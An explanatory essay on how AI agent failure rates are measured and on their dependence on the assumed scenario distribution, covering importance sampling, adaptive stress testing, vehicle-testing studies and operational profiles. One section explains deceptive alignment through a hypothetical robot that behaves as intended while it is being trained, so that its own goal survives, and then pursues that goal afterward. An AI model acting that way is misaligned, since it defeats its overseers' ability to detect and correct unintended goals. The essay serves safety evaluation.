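# Agent failure rates and the operating distribution they assume

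## What a failure rate measures

The failure rate of an AI agent is the average chance that a run ends in failure. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over many steps, such as the controller of a robot, the driving software of a car, or a language model that operates a computer. Engineers estimate failure rates before they put an agent to use, often in simulation, where a crash does no physical damage. For example, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing fell about once in 110,000 runs.

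A failure rate such as "once in 110,000" can be true or false only after the evaluator has specified the agent and its settings, what counts as a failure, and the distribution of scenarios in which the agent runs.

A model's failure rate depends partly on its settings. One setting, called temperature, controls how much chance enters into a language model's choice of each word. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which changing the temperature alone changes the score. A model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly across the questions, from one third to certainty. On average, it gets two thirds of them right. At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer with the higher probability, so it always gets a question right if its chance was better than even, and always gets it wrong otherwise. Its average score rises to three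 quarters, which lowers the failure rate from one in three to one in four.

The failure test is the yes-or-no rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. For the humanoid, a run fails if the head drops below a fixed height. In the driving simulator that Uesato and colleagues also used, a run fails if the car hits a wall. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) give each run a numerical score and count a failure when the score reaches a threshold, so lowering the threshold can only raise the failure rate. Choosing a good test is hard, but from here on we assume that this problem has been solved and that the test would flag any run in which an agent pursued a wrong goal. Only the distribution of scenarios then remains in question.

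### The formula

A scenario, written x, is one complete set of starting conditions and disturbances in which the agent runs: the pose in which the humanoid begins, the shape of the track, the pushes that a controller has to resist. Two runs of the same scenario can end differently, because the agent may choose its actions partly at random and the environment may respond at random. The per-scenario failure probability, f(x), is the chance that the agent fails in scenario x. The nominal distribution, P, assigns each scenario its probability P(x). The failure rate p is the average of f(x) over P:

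p = Σ P(x) · f(x)

The sum runs over all scenarios and becomes an integral when scenarios vary continuously. Uesato and colleagues write the same quantity as p = E[c(X, Z)], where c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, X is a scenario drawn from P, and Z is all randomness that the experimenter neither observes nor controls. Averaging c over Z for a fixed scenario x gives f(x), and averaging f(x) over P gives p.

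Evaluators have some freedom over what to specify in the scenario x and what to leave to chance. Uesato and colleagues include only the starting conditions in x. Delecki and colleagues include disturbances at every time step to the sensors, the agent's choices and the environment's responses. The more a scenario specifies, the closer its failure probability f(x) comes to 0 or 1. The average failure rate p stays the same as long as the joint distribution of all these factors does not change.

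P can come from different sources. Delecki and colleagues call the distribution that designers anticipate in operation "nominal", and they note that designers typically build the distribution of disturbances from real-world data or expert knowledge. Software reliability engineers call the anticipated distribution the operational profile. The humanoid's starting poses came from a fixed distribution over standing positions that is part of the simulated task.

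### One agent, two rates

An invented example shows how much a failure rate can depend on P. A robot carries boxes through a warehouse and fails if it drops one. It faces only three scenarios: a clear aisle, an aisle where another robot crosses its path, and a wet floor. Warehouse A is dry and quiet, while Warehouse B has more traffic and a leaking roof.

| Scenario | f(x) | P(x) in A | P(x) · f(x) in A | P(x) in B | P(x) · f(x) in B |
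|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 0.60 | 0.0006 |
| Crossing robot | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |
| Wet floor | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.10 | 0.0200 |
| **Failure rate p** | | | **0.0038** | | **0.0236** |

The robot drops a box about once in 263 trips in warehouse A and about once in 42 trips in warehouse B. Its software, settings and failure rate in each condition, f(x), are the same in both. Weighting the conditions differently would give rates from one in 1,000 (if the aisle were always clear) to one in five (if the floor were always wet). So "this robot fails once in 263 trips" describes the robot and warehouse A together.

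In warehouse A, the wet floor accounts for one trip in a hundred but more than half of the failure rate. When failures are rare, a few unlikely scenarios often make up most of p, so p depends heavily on how accurately the evaluator has set their weights. A scenario to which P assigns probability zero adds nothing to p, even if the agent fails in it every time.

### What a confidence interval covers

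Nobody knows the values of f(x) in advance, so the evaluator draws scenarios from P, runs the agent in them and reports the share of runs that failed. That share can be misleading for three reasons.

A measured failure rate varies partly because of chance within each scenario. The robot fails once in a hundred tries when another robot crosses its path, but any one try shows only a success or a failure. The rate also varies because of sampling error. The evaluator draws a finite number of scenarios, and a few hundred draws from warehouse A might include six wet floors or none. Miller combines both sources in one formula: the variance of an average score over n questions is the variance between questions plus the average variance within a question, all divided by n. If the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6, so two thirds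 of the variance comes from chance within questions. For the robot in warehouse A, the within-scenario share is about nine tenths. An evaluator can reduce that part by running each scenario several times, and can reduce both parts by drawing more scenarios.

An ordinary confidence interval covers only these two sources. After 100,000 trips in warehouse A with a measured rate of 0.38 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.42 percent. Even this interval can be too narrow if some trials are closely related. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the error was about three times what the usual calculation gives once he allowed for questions that share a passage. An evaluator who runs an agent in many slight variations on a few situations can underestimate the error in the same way.

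The remaining source of error is that P may be the wrong distribution. Suppose the evaluator misjudged the roof, and wet floors make up two percent of trips in warehouse A instead of one, and clear aisles one percentage point less. The true failure rate is then about 0.58 percent, far outside the interval. Another million simulated trips would narrow the interval around the wrong number. Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million episodes of their humanoid task to measure one failure probability to within about 20 percent, and that precision applies only to the distribution of starting poses they used.

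Miller states that his method assumes a test's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions, and his interval concerns the average over that population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates two quantities that test reports often conflate. As the trade outlet Executive Gov summarises them, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. An estimate of generalized accuracy has to allow for error from sampling the questions, which does not arise when the set is fixed. Neither quantity shows whether the questions resemble the ones users will ask.

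Researchers who simulate queues and factories have studied this third source for decades under the name "input uncertainty". *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (Xie, Nelson and Barton, 2020) uses the example of a network of four service stations. The modeller has to estimate how often customers arrive, how long each station takes and where customers go next, all from limited real data. More simulation reduces the simulation error, but reducing input uncertainty takes more real-world data, if it can be obtained. Xie, Nelson and Barton warn that input uncertainty can overwhelm simulation error, and that ignoring it may lead to "unfounded confidence".

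They also build a wider interval that includes some of the third source. However, their method assumes that the modeller knows the general shape of each input distribution, that the inputs are independent of one another, and that the data come from the true distributions. It helps if someone counted wet floors on too few days, but not if they counted them in a different warehouse or if nobody thought of wet floors at all.

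### When the agent meets other scenarios

The deployment distribution, written P′, is the distribution of scenarios the agent meets in use. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution used in training or testing and the one the agent meets later. Moving the robot from warehouse A to warehouse B is an ordinary example. Warehouse B has more wet floors, and the robot is a little clumsy on them.

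Agents that learn by trial and error can also fail under a shift because they have learned an unintended goal. Training rewards behaviour, and more than one goal can lead to the same behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes a training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The designers want light, but an agent that seeks light and an agent that seeks button presses will both press the button as often as they can. Button-pressing is here a proxy goal, an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training as the intended one. A proxy may also be easier to learn than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) suggests that this happens when the proxy depends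 on simpler features of the environment or comes with more frequent rewards.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The standard example is a video game, adapted by Langosco and colleagues, in which the agent is meant to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, and the agent learned to get there past obstacles and enemies. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

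The reward in this game was correct, since the agent earned it only for reaching the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same example to argue that a perfectly specified goal does not rule the problem out. The agent also kept its skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between this kind of failure and a loss of skill with another agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map, which is a failure of competence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner skilfully and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than it would have if it had got stuck.

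For Shah and colleagues, an agent has a goal in a given setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing some task well, so words like "goal" and "pursue" need not imply an inner life. Someone who doubts that software can want anything can still accept that the agent in the video game runs past coins. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent is also able to do the intended task in the new setting.

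Deceptive alignment requires more of the agent. A model is deceptively aligned if it has unintended goals and behaves well while it believes it is being trained or tested. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The designers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is corner B. It will run five times, and the designers can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, training leaves its goal unchanged, and it can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that knows this and cares about all five runs will therefore reach B most often by going to A until training ends. Because the example stipulates the robot's knowledge and goal, it offers no evidence about how often training produces such agents.

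The coin-game agent fails when the coin moves. The robot on the grid fails once training ends, even though the corners stay where they are, so an evaluator who varied only the grid's layout could miss the failure.

People who work with failure rates disagree about what a low rate shows when agents like these are possible. One view is that the rate is valid for the stated conditions of use that P describes, and that nobody should apply it to others. Another is that a low rate is no evidence that the agent has the intended goal, because P may rarely produce scenarios in which the intended goal and a proxy call for different behaviour. A third is that evaluators can correct the estimate by widening P to include enough of those scenarios.

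## How rare failures are estimated in simulation

Plain Monte Carlo sampling, the simplest way to estimate a failure rate, draws scenarios from P and counts the failures. It works well for a warehouse robot that drops a box once in 263 trips, but badly for an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs, because most tests of a practical size will contain no failures. Importance sampling estimates the same rate from far fewer runs, and adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way an agent could fail. Both methods rely on P and cannot correct it if it is wrong.

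### Why plain sampling is slow

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each run, and the evaluator makes n independent runs with scenarios drawn from P. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−np) and drops to 5 percent when np reaches about 3. If p were higher than about 3/n, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failure, so an evaluator who sees none can put a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on p. A thousand runs without a failure give a bound of 3 in 1,000, and a bound of one in a million requires three million such runs.

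The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested falls about once in 110,000 runs, so an evaluator needs about 330,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall. The agent's training took about 275,000 runs, and a test of that length would miss every fall about one time in twelve. Most evaluators test for much less time than they train. The formula in the paper's appendix gives about a 14 percent chance of seeing no failure in 2/p runs, where p is the probability of failure per run, although the appendix incorrectly puts that chance above one half. Uesato and colleagues also imagine a carmaker for whom a single crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95 percent confidence that its crash rate is below one in 100 million miles, the carmaker would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash.

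Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. The number of failures in n runs has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), so the relative error of the estimate is √((1 − p)/(np)). Reducing that error to ε takes about 1/(pε²) runs. For a 10 percent error this is 100/p, or 11 million runs for the humanoid. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) give a figure of about 100 billion runs for a failure probability of one in a billion, which they consider possible in safety-critical work. The number of runs grows as 1/p, so an agent that fails one-tenth as often needs ten times as many runs for the same relative error.

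### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a different distribution, called the proposal and written Q, in which failures are more common. It then corrects for the change. The derivation starts from the formula for the failure rate and multiplies and divides each term by Q(x):

p = Σ P(x) · f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over Q. To estimate it, the evaluator draws n scenarios from Q, records cᵢ = 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not, and multiplies each result by the weight w(xᵢ) = P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ):

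p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · cᵢ

If Q produces a scenario ten times as often as P does, each failure there counts for one tenth. The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions would be p. In scenario x the average of c is f(x), so each term of the sum has average Σ Q(x) · w(x) · f(x), and Q cancels to leave Σ P(x) · f(x).

Here is the calculation for warehouse A, using a proposal under which the robot encounters wet floors ten times as often as under P. The last two columns give the expected results of 10,000 runs.

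| Scenario | P(x) | Q(x) | Weight P/Q | f(x) | Failures in 10,000 runs from Q | Failures × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.286 | 0.001 | 7 | 9 |
| Crossing robot | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 20 | 9 |
| Wet floor | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 200 | 20 |
| **Total** | | | | | **227** | **38** |

Dividing 38 by 10,000 gives 0.0038, the failure rate for warehouse A. Plain sampling would reach the same number from 38 actual failures instead of 227. More failures make the estimate steadier, and this proposal needs just under half as many runs as plain sampling for the same precision.

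Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate's variance is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √f(x), which for the warehouse means 68 percent clear aisles, 21 percent crossing robots and 11 percent wet floors. Even this ideal proposal only cuts the number of runs needed by about half, because the robot sometimes drops a box in a clear aisle by chance, and these drops can't be predicted from the scenario. The reduction is much larger when the scenario largely determines the outcome. If it determined the outcome completely, the best proposal would draw only failures, each in proportion to its probability under P. Every weight would then equal p, and one run would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, so practical methods try to approximate it.

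For the estimate to be unbiased, Q must give some probability to every scenario that has some probability under P and in which the agent can fail. Suppose the evaluator leaves out clear aisles because they seem too easy, and splits the runs evenly between crossing robots and wet floors. The estimate then settles at 0.0029 instead of 0.0038, however many runs the evaluator makes. The evaluator could not detect the error from the results, because the missing failures occur in scenarios that nobody ran.

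A proposal can also meet the condition and still give misleading estimates. If Q draws clear aisles once in a thousand runs, each failure there has a weight of 900 and turns up only once in a million runs. Nearly every test of ordinary length would miss these failures and report a rate that is too low, and the occasional test that caught one would report a rate that is far too high. The errors average out to zero over many tests, but that doesn't make a single test reliable.

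P is the numerator of every weight, so failures in a scenario that P rules out get a weight of zero. Any proposal that meets the condition leads to 0.0038 for warehouse A, and a better proposal gets there faster. The answer moves toward warehouse B's 0.0236 only if the evaluator puts warehouse B's distribution in the numerator.

### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues built their proposals with a neural network that predicts f(x), and tested it on their driving and humanoid tasks. In the driving task, twelve numbers fix each track's waypoints and curves. Under P, the waypoints are random and no track crosses itself. For the humanoid's starting poses, the researchers ran a separately trained agent 100,000 times, discarded every run in which it fell and the first ten seconds of the others, and took poses from what remained. They did this to make sure that standing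 was possible from each pose. As a result, P consists of poses that another competent agent had reached without falling.

The researchers trained the failure predictor on records from the agent's own training, because a finished agent that falls once in 110,000 runs supplies almost no examples of failure. Earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often. The researchers trained the network to predict whether a given version would fail, based on the scenario, the stage of training and the amount of random noise then in the agent's actions. They left out the beginning of training, when the agent fails very often. The method needs no extra runs, because the training records already exist.

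The researchers use a simplified case to explain why this can work. In it, f is the product of two factors, one for how difficult the scenario is and one for how weak the agent is. Weak agents fail often, which provides plenty of data for learning the first factor. The second is hard to learn for a strong agent, but an error in it only multiplies the whole prediction by a constant, which leaves the proposal unchanged. The network therefore only has to get the relative difficulty of scenarios roughly right.

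To find a failure, the program draws a batch of scenarios from P (1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses), runs the agent in the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats until the agent fails. To estimate the rate, it draws a scenario from P and keeps it with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted chance of failure, then weights the results as above. Running the network takes almost no computation compared with simulating a run, so the program can discard most scenarios.

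| | Driving, plain | Driving, with predictor | Humanoid, plain | Humanoid, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate p within a factor of three, with 95 percent reliability | 11,000 | 750 | about 510,000 | 15,000 |

On the humanoid task, the time needed to find one fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The improvement was smaller for estimating the failure rate, a factor of 34 compared with about 3,100 for finding a failure. This is expected because a search can return to the worst pose found so far, while an estimate has to cover every kind of fall. The researchers knew the true failure rate in each case from very long plain runs, so the comparison checks accuracy as well as speed.

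They also used both methods to compare 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 plain runs, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so plain sampling could not distinguish among those 36. (The 500,000 must be the total for all 50 versions, or about 10,000 runs each, because all but two of them fell in a later check with 160,000 runs per version.) Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one they would have picked by plain sampling. Simply taking the last version was not safe, because reliability went up and down during training.

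The predictor assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the two sets of failures look nothing alike. They also tried a simpler method, rerunning the scenarios in which the agent had failed during training. One of the humanoid agents no longer fell in any of those scenarios but still fell in others, which shows that the relation between earlier and later failures can be loose. The predictor did better because it generalised from old failures to new poses.

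The paper also describes some safeguards. A predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate the chance of failure, which is the safer error. The humanoid version also predicts a higher chance of failure for poses unlike any in its records. An evaluator can run plain sampling alongside and trust its estimate whenever it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the computation.

Neither task involved an agent with a wrong goal, so we can only infer what the assumption implies for such agents. In the coin game, an early agent dies on obstacles and enemies, so a predictor trained on its record would learn to pick out levels with many of them. The coin never moved in training, so the record doesn't link its position to failure. The finished agent clears the obstacles but fails when the coin has moved. Suppose P puts the coin elsewhere in one level out of 10,000. The predictor could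 easily rate such a level as safe if it had few obstacles, and guided sampling would then draw it even less often than plain sampling does. The estimate would still be unbiased, but in a test of practical length it would probably be too low.

The safeguards might not catch this. An unfamiliar scenario gets a higher prediction only if it looks unfamiliar in the features the network has learned, and a network that learned to predict deaths on obstacles may not represent the position of a coin. Plain sampling alongside would eventually find the failure, but would still need about 1/p runs. The factor of 34 is therefore good evidence about falls and crashes that come from lack of skill, but not about failures that appear only once an agent has become skilled.

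Uesato and colleagues also searched only among tracks and poses drawn from P, the distribution on which the agent trained. This suits their purpose, since a failure that P never produces would have a weight of zero. In the original coin game, though, a search limited to the training distribution would never test the agent with the coin moved.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches, often with reinforcement learning, for the most likely path to failure under a nominal model of disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* for systems that make a long series of decisions, where a failure may require an unlucky combination of events over many seconds. They point out that in many settings some failure is always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into one's lane too late for any driver to avoid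 a collision. Finding a failure is therefore not very informative unless one also knows how likely it was.

The method turns the environment into an opponent. At each time step, a learning program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft, and the system under test responds. The nominal model assigns each disturbance a probability density given the current state, and the likelihood of the whole path is the product of these densities. The program receives a reward with the following parts:

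- at each step before the end, the logarithm of the disturbance's density under the nominal model
- at the end of a run that failed, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run that did not fail, a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing

Adding the logarithms of densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so a program that maximises its total reward also maximises the likelihood of the path. The bonus and the penalty must be far enough apart that any path to a failure scores higher than any path without one. Among the paths that reach a failure, the most likely one then scores highest. The miss distance ranks runs that don't reach a failure by how close they came, which speeds up the search considerably.

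Lee and colleagues applied this to ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing to warn pilots of an impending collision and instruct them to climb or descend. A run counted as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The simulation drew the aircraft's starting positions, and the pilots' manoeuvres when they had no instruction to follow, from a statistical model that researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to a large body of radar data from the whole US airspace. The simulated pilots obeyed ACAS X's instructions perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three for later ones. The simulated radar had no noise.

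The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. It found none in the other 82, but could not show whether a near collision was impossible in those encounters or just hard to find. The 18 percent is not a failure rate, because the researchers had chosen starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and the program then steered each encounter toward the worst outcome. A later version of ACAS X had a near collision about 1.7 times in 10,000 in almost six million simulated encounters drawn from the radar-based model without such steering. On another standard set of encounters, the same version had a rate of 1.9 in 100.

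Many of the failures depended on timing. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the first pilot reacted, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot manoeuvred against the instruction during the delay before obeying it, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated toward another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these sudden manoeuvres to be "even more rare than our model predicts". The real system alerts pilots to nearby traffic well before it gives them an instruction, and an alerted pilot is less likely to blunder. The simulator did not include the effect of these alerts, so it overestimated how likely the blunders were.

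"Most likely" here means most likely according to the model. Errors in the model can also cause the search to miss failures. The simulated pilots always obeyed in the end and the radar had no noise, so no search in this simulator could find a near collision caused by a pilot ignoring an instruction or by a false radar reading. In tests with three aircraft, the researchers used a different model for the starting positions, which placed the aircraft on a circle, all pointing at its centre. The search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, but none involved high turn rates, which had played a part in the two-aircraft tests. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to the change of model.

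A failure can be worth knowing about even if its estimated likelihood is unreliable. In some of the three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received contradictory messages from the other two, and ACAS X told all three to climb at the same rate. They then flew toward one another without gaining vertical separation. This happened because the mechanism that coordinates aircraft works only in pairs. The problem could be recognized without an accurate model of pilots, and the developers already knew about it and were working on it.

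Adaptive stress testing produces examples of failures, so it cannot replace an estimate of p. Corso and colleagues also show that it can settle on one kind of failure and ignore others that contribute to the rate. Their own method for estimating p also learns which disturbances to choose in each state, but it tries to reproduce the whole distribution of failures instead of finding the single most likely one. It weights each failed run by the product, over all time steps, of the disturbance's probability under the nominal model divided by its probability under the learned model, called the proposal. They train several proposals together to give each kind of failure a chance of being covered. They tested the method only on a simulated pendulum balanced by a controller, a far smaller problem than air traffic. Delecki and colleagues (2024) also use proposals that depend on the current state.

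### Where the distribution of traffic came from

Testing a self-driving car in simulation requires a model of how the cars around it drive. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first attempts to do this for a complete driving system, including its cameras. The researchers simulated six cars, including the one under test, on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a fraction of a second. Time to collision is the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if they continued as they were.

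The researchers built P, which they call the base distribution, partly from data and partly by hand. They trained a group of neural networks to imitate the drivers in videos of real traffic that the US Department of Transportation had collected on that stretch of road. They then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 numbers in the networks' last layer, so that each draw from it gives a slightly different style of driving. They postulated the starting conditions. For example, each car's initial speed follows a hump-shaped curve between 10 and 20 metres per second, and P gives zero probability to any initial speed outside that range.

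O'Kelly and colleagues found dangerous runs with the cross-entropy method, a form of importance sampling that shifts the distribution it samples from, over many rounds, toward the runs that came closest to a collision. The final distribution boxed in the car under test and made the cars behind it about 20 percent faster. Sampling from this distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling, a smaller gain than on the humanoid task.

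The cross-entropy method's accuracy was mixed. For a version of the car that steered without cameras, the researchers made 1.3 million plain runs as a reference. With a threshold of 0.14 seconds, the reference gave 12 dangerous runs per million and the cross-entropy method gave 20, with a standard error of 9, which is reasonable agreement. With a threshold of 0.19 seconds, the reference gave 1,330 per million and the cross-entropy method gave 1,080, about two and a half standard errors lower. Chance could explain the gap, but the proposal had adapted to the smaller threshold and may have undersampled some of the milder incidents, which one would expect to make the estimate too low.

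None of this tests whether real drivers behave like the simulated drivers that imitate them. O'Kelly and colleagues say that their rate is meaningful only to the extent that the base distribution can be estimated, and note that the videos contain no information on how people drive around autonomous cars.

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied the approach to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system for highways made by Comma AI. OpenPilot had by then driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. Each simulated run put it on a one-kilometre road with five other cars for ten seconds. The model of human drivers came from the earlier study. One draw from that model controls all five cars in a run, so a run is unlikely to include a reckless driver among careful ones.

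The weather distribution was new, and the researchers set it by hand. The sun's altitude is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 degrees, so no run takes place at night. Cloudiness is low in half of the runs and high in the other half, and rain falls whenever cloudiness reaches 70 on the simulator's scale. Their formulas give rain in about 42 percent of runs, much more often than it rains on most highways. This affects the result because heavy rain and low sun shining into the camera were the main causes of failure.

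Norden and colleagues reached the rare failures by adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. The program simulates a batch of runs, measures the time to collision in each, and replaces the safest runs with altered copies of the more dangerous ones. It then repeats this with a stricter danger threshold. It alters the copies so that the runs still follow P, restricted to those that pass the threshold. If one run in ten passes each threshold, the probability of passing four is one in 10,000. The researchers then trained a proposal distribution on these failures and, with it, needed about one-hundredth as many simulations as plain sampling for the same confidence.

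They put OpenPilot's failure rate at roughly one in 10,000 runs, where a failure is a time to collision below a tenth of a second. At 20 metres per second a ten-second run covers 200 metres, so the rate is about one failure in 1,250 miles. Their reference value came from 160,000 plain runs, which at that rate contain only about 16 failures and so have a sampling error of about 25 percent. The rain probably causes more error than that. The system they tested also differs from the one customers use. Most cars with OpenPilot have a radar, which the simulator could not model, and the real system switches itself off when the driver looks away. The researchers acknowledge that a car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes.

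The findings about the causes are more reliable. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car in front. The planning software made poor use of that uncertainty, and OpenPilot accelerated into the other car. Neither component had failed badly by itself, so testing each separately might well have missed the problem. Comma AI could fix it regardless of how often low sun actually occurs.

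Norden and colleagues warn that their estimate of the failure rate is biased if the base distribution is wrong, and they say that how to build and validate that distribution remains an open research question. Later work on faster estimation has mostly left that question open. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) improves on splitting by using the slope of the safety score to steer runs toward failure. The paper takes the base distribution, P, as given, "so all failures are in the modeled domain by definition".

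## The view that the rate is sound for stated conditions of use

Reliability engineers have always tied a failure rate to an environment, so they don't regard its dependence on P as a flaw. Lyu, in the *Introduction* to a handbook of the field, defines software reliability as the probability of operating without failure "for a specified period of time in a specified environment". On this view, a failure rate without an environment is incomplete, like a boiling point without a pressure. Every empirical quantity holds under some conditions, and engineers ask only that those conditions be reported with it.

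They have a further reason when the system is software. Part of hardware's chance of failing comes from physical decay, but programs do not wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a program's answer to each input is either correct or incorrect, and that its errors look random because its inputs arrive at random from its surroundings. For such a program, f(x) is always 0 or 1, and all the probability in the failure rate comes from P.

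There is also plenty of practical evidence that reliability depends on the environment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, call it a truism that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another. The US National Academies note that identical military systems can have very different reliabilities in developmental and operational testing. Developmental tests usually take place under carefully controlled conditions, with operators who know the system well.

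### How engineers build an operational profile

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, turned the idea of a specified environment into a procedure. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes the operational profile as a quantitative description of how a system will be used. His aim was partly economic. He had managed software projects under pressure to deliver faster and more cheaply, and developers can use a profile to decide which functions deserve most of their effort.

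Musa later explained the steps for practitioners in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. His example is Fone Follower, a disguised AT&T product that forwards a subscriber's calls and faxes. The team lists the system's operations, such as processing a fax call, estimates how often each one occurs, and divides each estimate by the total. Musa says the estimates are usually easier to get than engineers fear. Usage data may exist for an earlier release or a similar system, and the business case for a new product normally has to predict how much customers will use each function.

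The probabilities for the first three operations below come from slides by Musa (1999). The daily counts and the failure figures are invented.

| Operation | Uses per day | Probability | Test cases out of 500 | Failures per 10,000 uses | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 18,000 | 0.18 | 90 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, unanswered | 17,000 | 0.17 | 85 | 2 | 0.34 |
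| Fax call | 15,000 | 0.15 | 75 | 20 | 3.00 |
| Everything else | 50,000 | 0.50 | 250 | 1 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **1.00** | **500** | | **4.02** |

The system fails about four times in 10,000 uses, and fax calls account for three quarters of those failures. In the article, Musa gives fax calls 17 percent of the 500 test cases, or 85, instead of the 75 that the slides imply. He changed details of the real project, so the mismatch doesn't matter much, but it shows how the failure rate depends on the mix of uses. Moving two percentage points from "everything else" to fax calls raises the rate by 9 percent, from 4.02 to 4.40 failures per 10,000 uses.

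Musa argues that even a profile with errors is far better than none. This is easy to accept when the profile only divides up testing effort, since ten more or fewer fax tests will rarely matter. The argument is less reassuring when the profile is used to calculate a failure rate, as with the misjudged roof in warehouse A.

The profile is also less precise within operations. Usage data support the weights of the operations, but Musa's testers choose among kinds of input within each operation with equal probability. If a fax could go to four kinds of destination and nine in ten faxes went to local numbers, only a quarter of the fax tests would use local numbers. Testers also run critical operations more often than their use alone would justify, so a rate computed from these tests needs the same kind of reweighting as importance sampling.

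During the final tests, a program invokes operations at random according to the profile, and the team compares the frequency of failures with a target it set beforehand. Musa suggests considering release when the frequency falls to half the target. If the frequency rises, he says, the usual cause is a change to the system or to how often the testers select each operation. Musa reports that when AT&T applied the whole approach to a telephone switching system, problems reported by customers fell by a factor of ten. Musa is the method's main advocate, and the figure compares two releases of one product, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the profile.

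### What a deployment decision needs

Someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know how much harm to expect from it. If the system will run N times and a failure causes an average loss of C, the expected loss is N · p · C, where p is the average probability of failure over those N runs. Littlewood and Strigini apply this reasoning to the seemingly extreme requirement that critical equipment on civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

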